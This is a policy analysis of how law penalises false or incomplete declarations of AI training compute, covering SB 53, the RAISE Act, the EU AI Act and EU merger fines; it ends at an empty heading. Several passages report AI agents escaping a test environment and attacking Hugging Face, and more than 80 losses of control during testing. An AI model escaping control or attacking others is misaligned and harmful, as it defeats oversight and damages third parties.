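# Penalties for False or Incomplete Declarations of AI Training Activity

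## What makes a declaration of AI training false or incomplete?

A training declaration is a statement that an AI developer makes to a public authority about a planned, ongoing or finished training run. European Union law already requires one for the largest models. Several proposals for slowing AI development go further and would ban large training runs unless an authority grants an exemption based on the developer's own declaration. A government that adopts such a system has to define what counts as a false or incomplete declaration before it can decide how large the penalty should be and whether to penalize the company, the people who signed, or both. Defining the offence is difficult because experts disagree about how to count the quantity that the developer declares.

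Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve its performance. Developers usually do this in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of data gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the model on smaller, chosen data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term "training run" to all of these stages.

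The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate training compute (C) by multiplying the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in operations per second (H), and the share of that peak the chips reach (U). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as C = N · L · H · U. For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 117 days at 40% of peak perform about 8 × 10^25 operations.

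A declaration covers more than compute. Under the draft treaty, a state would report each large training run before it starts, including all the training code and data and an estimate of total operations. It would also file a register of its large chip clusters and their locations, and renew it every 90 days. The purpose of a run matters too, because the treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. An authority might also ask for start and end dates and the safeguards the developer promises to maintain, and it would want to know about later changes to any of this information.

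The authority relies on the developer's answers because it has little other evidence when it decides. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so they use compute as a proxy. The developer is the first to know how much compute it will use because it books the chips months ahead. A company that rents out computing power could check the developer's figure against its billing data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), but this helps only when the developer rents.

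As of late 2026, no general moratorium on AI training appears to be in force anywhere. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that the United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI development. The state laws covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In September 2026 lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). But Wiblin, writing after the November elections in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw no majority large enough to override a presidential veto of slowdown rules. Penalties for lying to obtain a moratorium exemption would therefore have to be designed. Proposals also differ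 on how much computation to allow in training. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four would prohibit training above a set limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

### Five ways to misreport

Suppose a moratorium exempts training runs of up to 10^26 operations. A developer declares 8 × 10^25, receives an exemption, and later uses another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is 10% over the limit. Whether and how the developer misreported depends on facts beyond this total.

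The clearest case is a false figure, as when a developer plans from the start to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations but declares a total of 8 × 10^25.

A half-truth is harder to detect than an outright false statement. For example, a developer may accurately declare that "pre-training will use 8 × 10^25 operations" but omit the fine-tuning it has already scheduled. An official who reads the declaration will then underestimate how much training is planned.

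An omission occurs when a developer leaves out all or part of an answer that the form requires, such as by listing three data centres when it runs four. This is a breach only because a rule required the answer. A developer that doesn't disclose fine-tuning has a decent defence if the form has no question about it, so enforcement depends heavily on how officials draft the form.

A developer may also file late or never. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the compute threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. Whether a filing is late therefore depends partly on what the developer knew and when. A statute that punishes only false statements would not cover a developer that files nothing.

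Finally, a declaration may be accurate when it is made but left uncorrected when the plan changes. For example, a developer might honestly intend to stop at 8 × 10^25, find the model disappointing, and keep training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should still monitor its actual and expected compute throughout training and the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total will cross the threshold. A developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold must likewise return to the Commission if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to rest on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". Without an express duty to update, a developer can argue that it described its original plan accurately and that the law did not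 require it to report the change.

### State of mind, materiality and sanctions

A wrong figure may be an accident or a deliberate deception, so most legal systems grade the offence by the developer's state of mind. Under strict liability, the authority only has to show that the figure was wrong. Negligence means that a reasonably careful developer would have caught the error. Recklessness means that the developer saw a serious risk that the figure was wrong and filed anyway. Knowledge means that the developer knew the figure was false. Wilfulness usually also requires that the developer knew it was breaking the law, though statutes and courts use that word in different ways.

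The offence becomes harder to prove as the law requires more about the signer's state of mind. If the signer must know the declaration is false, they have a reason not to ask the engineers too many questions. A recklessness standard removes much of that incentive, since choosing not to look can itself be reckless. Strict liability removes the incentive altogether but punishes careful developers as well as dishonest ones. The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised development over its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption may be tolerable between governments, but a criminal court would probably be reluctant to apply it to an engineer.

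A false statement must also be material, meaning that it could affect the decision of the person relying on it. The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is material. Declaring 5.0 × 10^25 for a run of 5.4 × 10^25 would rarely change a decision. The error is proportionally much smaller if a developer declares 9.9 × 10^25 for a run of 10.1 × 10^25, but it makes an illegal run appear legal. A wrong street address could also be material if it sends inspectors to an empty building.

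Honest estimates vary, so a rule needs some tolerance, but that tolerance can be wide enough to cover a material error. Under the EU's rule, the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported number. If a developer declares 8 × 10^25, the true figure can be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and the top of that range is above the example's limit. This margin does little harm where exceeding the limit only triggers paperwork. Where exceeding it makes the run illegal, the authority would do better to require that the declared figure stay under the limit even after adding the margin, which here would cap declarations at about 7.7 × 10^25.

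Three kinds of sanction are available. A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state without a criminal conviction. Criminal punishment means a fine or prison after conviction, normally on proof of a guilty state of mind. The authority can also withdraw permission by cancelling the exemption, stopping the run or refusing the next application. This requires no finding of blame, because an exemption granted on wrong facts is defective in any case. The EU guidelines already include a limited version of this sanction, since the Commission may reject arguments it had accepted from a developer once it learns that the information was faulty.

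### Does the fine-tuning count?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the manoeuvre behind the example. A developer has a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute and wants a more capable one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the old one on general-purpose data instead. The compute used for fine-tuning is below the threshold on its own but above it when added to the original run. Whether the developer avoids the threshold this way depends on the rule for counting compute, and lawmakers have written several such rules.

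Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted fine-tuning only on models already above 10^26. California's later law, SB 53, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The table applies each rule's counting method to the example's limit of 10^26, even if the rule uses a different threshold.

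| Rule | Treatment of the 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unspecified | 8 or 11 × 10^25: open to dispute |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Ignored, since the starting model was below 10^26 | 8 × 10^25: under |
| SB 53 | Counted in full | 11 × 10^25: over |
| EU guidelines | Counted, apart from listed exclusions | Up to 11 × 10^25: probably over |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Counted if above 15% of the original compute | 11 × 10^25: over |
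| Scher and colleagues | Tested against a separate cap, a tenth of the main one | 3 × 10^25 against 10^25: over |

There are reasonable arguments for leaving fine-tuning out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives three: the known statistical laws relating compute to performance concern pre-training, fine-tuning is small by comparison, and it is impractical to measure because many different firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Pistillo and Villalobos add that fine-tuning typically took under 1% of pre-training compute and that one public repository held more than 80,000 modified versions of a single model family, Llama. These arguments describe practice in 2024 or earlier. A developer that uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on top of an original 8 × 10^25 has added 37.5%, far more than the routine fine-tuning described in these sources.

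The paper proposes counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one go or in total. It bases this threshold on published results on how a model's error falls as compute grows. Those results vary by about 1%, so an improvement needs to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real, and a 2% improvement takes 14.4% more compute. The paper argues that anything above this amounts to retraining. This rule leaves a gap near the limit. A developer could pre-train with 9.5 × 10^25, fine-tune with 1.4 × 10^25, stay under 15%, and finish over the limit at 1.09 × 10^26 with nothing to add to its declaration. The paper also cites a fine-tuning method that sharply improved performance on some tasks using 1% of the original compute or less. Counting all fine-tuning looks like the better rule for a moratorium exemption, because only a handful of developers would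 ever hold one and the worry about tens of thousands of hobbyists does not arise.

Whether a declared total is complete depends on which compute counts. The EU guidelines exclude compute spent on evaluating a model, on failed experiments and on auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning. If 1.2 × 10^25 of the developer's extra compute went on evaluations and a reward model, its total would fall to 9.8 × 10^25, which is under the limit. Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts, including for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the EU presumes a different firm becomes responsible for a modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute to modify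 it. The extra training in this example used 37.5% of the original compute, so a second firm that did it would have its own duty to declare, and the first developer's declaration of 8 × 10^25 would remain true.

So the example can be a real dispute about counting, and the best evidence of one is what the developer disclosed. Suppose the rule is as vague as Executive Order 14110. A developer that declares 8 × 10^25 operations, adds that it expects 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, and explains why it reads the rule as excluding fine-tuning has hidden nothing. The authority can disagree and refuse the exemption, but there is little to punish. A developer that reads the rule the same way but doesn't disclose the fine-tuning has told a half-truth and will find it much harder to show good faith. This is a strong reason to make developers declare their method along with their number, as the Commission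 does.

Even if the rule plainly counts everything, a developer can still make an honest error, though it is more likely to concern utilisation than fine-tuning. If the 20,000 chips reach 50% of their peak instead of the 40% the developer forecast from earlier runs, the same 117 days yield 10^26 operations without anyone having lied. The developer is at fault once its own monitoring shows the overrun and it fails to tell the authority. Fine-tuning on the scale of the example is harder to overlook, since 3 × 10^25 operations would occupy the same chips, at the original 40%, for about 44 days. The developer has not misreported if the team decided on the fine-tuning only after filing and reported the change before starting, and the authority then decides whether to allow it. The person who signed was reckless if they knew that the company always follows pre-training with heavy reinforcement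 learning, saw the chips booked for six more weeks and did not ask why. They lied if they had read a budget from before the filing date that showed 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

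## What do US state AI laws impose for false statements?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both rely on civil penalties against the company, and neither requires a named officer to vouch for the truth of its filings. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety documents and forbids certain false statements about risk. California does not require developers to declare their training compute, so a developer that hides 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning breaks no Californian rule on declaring it. The RAISE Act copies most of SB 53 and adds a filing that large developers must make before developing a model.

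### What SB 53 forbids

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars a frontier developer from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer, one that had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It may not mislead anyone about whether it follows that framework.

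A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer plainly breaks the ban if it falsely claims that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but probably not if it misstates how many chips it used, unless the state can show that the number misled people about one of these dangers.

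The ban applies to statements in any setting, including blog posts as well as filings, and the word "misleading" should cover half-truths as well as falsehoods. But the documents the act requires contain little of what a training declaration would. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. The required contents do not include training compute, the dates of the training run or the location of the chips.

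Compute still matters indirectly because it determines who has to comply. A developer that declares 8 × 10^25 operations but uses 1.1 × 10^26 has crossed the threshold, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning. If it also has the revenue of a large developer, it must publish a framework. If it doesn't, the state can penalise the missing document without proving that the false compute figure was a statement about catastrophic risk.

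The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that any competent safety team would have rejected is therefore not protected. This is close to the negligence standard in the earlier grading of offences, and the state doesn't need to prove that anyone knew the statement was false.

The good-faith exception does not apply to the act's other duties. A large developer also faces a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, and the act lists no good-faith defence for that failure. If a developer promised a safety test and never ran it, the state may find it easier to sue over the missing test than over the false claim that it took place.

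A dispute from February 2026 shows how such a case might go. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had classed as high-risk, without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", Fortune reported. Because developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, they may later rely on ambiguities in their own wording. They would have less room to do this in a training declaration if an authority drafted the questions. As of late November 2026, the state does not appear to have brought any penalty action under SB 53, including over this complaint.

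### A ban wider than its penalty

All frontier developers must obey the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A new laboratory with billions in investment and almost no revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations, lie about the model's dangers and face no penalty under that clause. The act preserves remedies under other laws, so the state might still try to use a general consumer protection statute.

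Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same cap applies to a forbidden statement, a missing or deficient document, an unreported incident and a failure to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect. These developers all have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the gain from an undeclared training run could be much larger.

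Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the concessions lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted mid-sized companies from the penalty, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

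The loss of the audits may matter as much as the lower cap. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If audits would have doubled the chance of a lie being discovered, dropping them and cutting the cap to a tenth reduced the largest expected penalty by a factor of 20. The doubling is hypothetical, and nobody has measured what the audits would have found.

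### One false claim in eight documents

The California Legislature set the cap "per violation" without defining a violation. Suppose a large developer claims to test all of its internal models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks but tests only half of them. It makes the claim in eight documents: its framework, the transparency reports for three models, and four quarterly summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

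The developer would argue that it told one lie and owes at most $1 million. The Attorney General would point out that the penalty applies to a developer that "makes a statement" in breach of the ban, and that this developer did so eight times and could owe up to $8 million. The second reading seems better to me on the wording, and it makes sense as policy because the developer had a fresh chance to tell the truth each time it filed. The Attorney General could then add a violation for the tests that the developer promised and skipped, or argue that a summary containing a false claim is not a compliant document. A court might well reject that last argument because it would count the same sentence twice. It could also count all eight statements but set each penalty far below the cap, since the amount depends on severity.

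A law on training declarations could avoid the argument by defining what counts as one violation. It could treat each signed declaration as a separate violation and add a penalty for each day that the developer leaves a known error uncorrected. SB 53 is weak on corrections. A large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But a developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report, so the act creates no express duty to correct a report that turns out to be wrong.

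### Little coverage of training in progress

SB 53 applies to a developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but most of the paperwork is due later. The transparency report is due when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, not counting outside testers. Before then, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If it has not assessed an unfinished model, it has nothing to summarise.

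Even the ban on false statements may not fully cover a model in training. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model whose training has used only 6 × 10^25 operations so far is not yet a frontier model, so the ban does not cover claims about its dangers. This argument is hard to reconcile with the definition of a frontier developer, which includes one that only intends to reach the threshold, but a court could accept it.

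This gap mattered in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most reportable incidents under the act involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

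OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but it then asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor such models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. As reported, the proposal would not require anyone to declare the size of a training run.

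### New York's filing before development

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, lawmakers settled on a version that replaces the original text and is modelled closely on California's law. Both laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception, but New York's penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one.

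Under the New York scale, the eight documents could bring penalties of $1 million for the first and $21 million for the other seven, or $22 million in all. That assumes "subsequent" means any later violation in the same case. If it means a violation committed after the state has already penalised the developer, the total would be $8 million. If all eight documents count as one violation, it would be $1 million. The act does not specify which reading is right.

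New York also requires a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and has paid its share of the office's costs. This is the closest either state comes to making training conditional on a declaration. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. California's incident reports carry no such express duty to update.

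The statement contains much less information than a training declaration. The act lists the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, but not the size, purpose or location of a planned training run. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Those powers might allow it to request planned training compute, although a developer could object that the legislature intended only a register of companies.

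The penalty attached to the disclosure statement is small but simple to impose. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information, or $365,000 for a full year. The office doesn't need to go to court, and the good-faith exception does not cover this penalty. The act does not specify whether the daily penalty starts when the developer files the false information or when someone notices it. A developer that lies but corrects the statement as soon as the office finds out might therefore pay very little. This penalty is in addition to others, and the Attorney General could argue that a false disclosure statement is also a non-compliant document, which would expose the developer to the million-dollar penalties.

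The act is also limited geographically to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would probably not cover a training run in a Texas data centre, managed by engineers in California, for a model not yet offered in New York.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum for a forbidden statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per subsequent violation |
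| Protection for honest error | Good faith and reasonableness together | The same, but not for the disclosure statement |
| Who can pay | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for the disclosure statement |
| Filing before training | None | Disclosure statement on identity and ownership |
| Penalty on officers or staff | None | None express |

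Neither law makes a manager or engineer pay for the company's false statement. New York's definition of "person" includes individuals, and its daily penalty provision begins with "any person", but the penalty accrues for each day "the entity" fails to act, which suggests that the company pays. The three contact people must receive the office's inquiries but do not vouch for the answers.

Audits could make either ban more effective by letting someone outside the company compare its claims with its records. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. California dropped them from SB 53 but has since returned to the idea, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes. One new law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and another, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors with standards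 for their independence. For a training declaration, an audit's usefulness would depend on whether the auditor sees the logs of how much computation the chips performed, since a review of published safety policies would not reveal a hidden fine-tuning run.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, in San Francisco Superior Court over its safety statements, using older laws. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its "unlawful" branch lets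 plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes, so an SB 53 violation could in principle form part of such a claim.

California's main allegation about OpenAI's statements is that the company falsely told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and testing these models, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI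 over hacking risks* (2026).

Part of the complaint concerns OpenAI's response to a subpoena that Bonta's office served in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the office's claim that detailed questions remain unanswered. According to the complaint, the response so far consists of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. SB 53's penalty clause would not clearly cover this, because it punishes a developer that withholds a document or incident report required by the act and has no separate penalty for giving investigators inadequate answers. An authority that depends on training declarations would want such a penalty, because it would test suspicious figures by asking follow-up questions.

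OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

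The state reportedly seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total is $400,000. If each defendant instead committed one violation for each of 100,000 customers who received a misleading assurance, the total is $500 million. A small penalty per violation can therefore add up to more than a large one if violations are counted more broadly, which is another reason for a declaration law to define expressly what counts as one violation.

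The state is also seeking injunctions and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not provide. A developer that gained a great deal from an undeclared training run could lose far more by giving up those profits than by paying a capped penalty, if the state could work out which profits came from the run.

The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for parties that the state may name later, but it names no executive. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June in a suit over ChatGPT, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. Naming an executive does not establish that he is liable, but it means that individuals may face claims under a state's general laws even where its AI statute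 omits them.

### Preemption and compelled speech

Federal law could preempt any of these state penalties. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that trains a model for the Defense Department might try to use the contract exception.

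Washington has tried several times to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing them and rejected it in July 2025. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a preemption clause proposed for the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. The same year, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state AI safety legislation, as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws or withhold money, but it cannot repeal a state statute, so an act of Congress is the greater threat. If Congress displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without creating penalties of its own, the country would have fewer sanctions for misleading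 statements about frontier AI than it has now. Suits under general consumer law might survive, depending on how Congress worded the act.

Developers can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI has used it to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. xAI also argued that the law was too vague. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), California opposed the company's request for an injunction in February 2026, arguing that the law compels only "factual and commercial information", does not require companies to reveal trade secrets, and gives enough guidance on what to disclose.

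The speech objection looks stronger against parts of SB 53 than against a training declaration. SB 53 requires developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, which involves judgement and even opinion. A compute total or a data-centre address is a fact, and it would go to an authority that could keep it confidential. A confidential filing also makes trade secrets easier to protect. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence still exists if the state later suspects that a redaction hid more than a trade secret.

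Vagueness is the more serious risk for a declaration law. A court may hesitate to penalise a developer over a number if the rule does not specify how to calculate it. SB 53 explicitly counts fine-tuning compute but does not mention compute used for evaluations or failed experiments, so a developer just over 10^26 operations could claim in good faith that it was under.

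## What do EU law, federal proposals and draft moratoria provide?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to penalizing false training declarations. It requires developers to report their training compute and lets the European Commission fine them for misleading answers. In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would punish several kinds of false report but would not require developers to declare their compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose prison and dissolution, mainly for breaking its bans. Draft treaties for halting frontier training set limits for governments, and national law would largely determine whether a developer that lies commits a crime.

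### The EU's fine for misleading information

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A provider (roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission when its model meets this threshold. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used and the training time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand the documentation and ask further questions.

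Under Article 101 of the act, the Commission can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, fails to answer a request, or breaks the act's other rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. A new laboratory with no revenue could still owe up to €15 million, but would face no penalty under SB 53.

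The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful provider that got the number wrong owes nothing. The Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates will cover many honest mistakes, but it should not protect a provider that knew the true total, because it applies only to best estimates.

The clause on misleading information also deals with requests from the Commission, so a provider might argue that it covers only replies to those requests, not notifications filed unprompted. The Commission could respond that a false notification breaches the duty to notify, which carries the same cap. For general-purpose models, the maximum penalty for misleading the Commission is the same as for breaking the substantive rules. Elsewhere in the act, misinformation is a lesser offence, and companies that mislead national authorities in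 reply to a request face a cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Article 101 does not expressly require a false statement to be material. For example, a developer might declare 8 × 10^25 operations but use 1.1 × 10^26. Both totals are far above the 10^25 threshold, so the false figure doesn't change the developer's main duties under the act. The Commission could still fine the developer, but it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A false declaration that hid a model from supervision entirely should therefore draw a larger fine.

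The company pays the fine. Its lawyers may answer a request for information, but the company remains responsible if their answer is misleading. The act does not require a named officer to certify the compute figure.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission appears to have imposed no fines under Article 101 by late November 2026, but a few months is a short time for an investigation. It can also request information without announcing it, so it may have made requests even though no case is public.

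### How the EU fined Facebook and General Electric

EU merger control offers a better record of how the Commission punishes companies that misinform it. Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers and wait for approval, much as a developer would wait for a moratorium exemption. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information, and up to 10% for completing a merger without approval.

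When Facebook notified the European Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission approved the purchase. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that this matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for two infringements, one in the notification and one in a later reply to questions.

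The Commission considered the infringements serious because it needs accurate information to review a merger. It found that Facebook had been at least negligent, since the company knew that matching was possible and that the question mattered to the review. It reduced the fine because Facebook had admitted the infringements and cooperated. The total fine was about a fifth of the maximum for two such infringements.

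In January 2017, General Electric notified the European Commission of its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades, and stated that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from a third party that General Electric was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine, which was still in development. The company withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one less than two weeks later. The Commission approved the deal, but in April 2019 it fined General Electric €52 million, about 5% of the maximum, for negligently giving incorrect information.

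In both cases the Commission fined the company without having to show that the false answer had changed its decision. It had cleared the WhatsApp purchase on grounds that did not depend on account matching, so that approval stood. Merger law also allows the Commission to revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information. That power would be more important than fines for a moratorium, because a developer that has gained a year's lead from an illegal training run may be happy to pay a fine and keep the model.

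If the Commission used the same proportions of the cap under the AI Act, a developer with €20 billion in turnover would pay roughly €30 million to €120 million. False or incomplete declarations may also be harder to detect than in the merger cases. Facebook's answer came under suspicion after WhatsApp publicly announced a new feature, and General Electric was showing its turbine to buyers. A developer has no comparable need to disclose that it fine-tuned a model for an extra six weeks.

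### The US reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came close to requiring training declarations in 2024. Executive Order 14110 had instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

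In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports regular. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a covered training run or planned one within six months. It would then answer questions about the training, its security measures and the results of safety tests. The proposal also covered very large computing clusters.

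The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully fail to provide required information, punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Prison might worry an executive, but the fine would be trivial to a company running 20,000 chips. Deliberate lies could bring a heavier sentence under the general federal law on false statements, which allows up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the government. That law would apply to a training declaration even if Congress created no specific offence.

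President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the rule, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final version. A declaration system that Congress creates by statute would be harder for a new president to abandon.

### The FRONTIER Act

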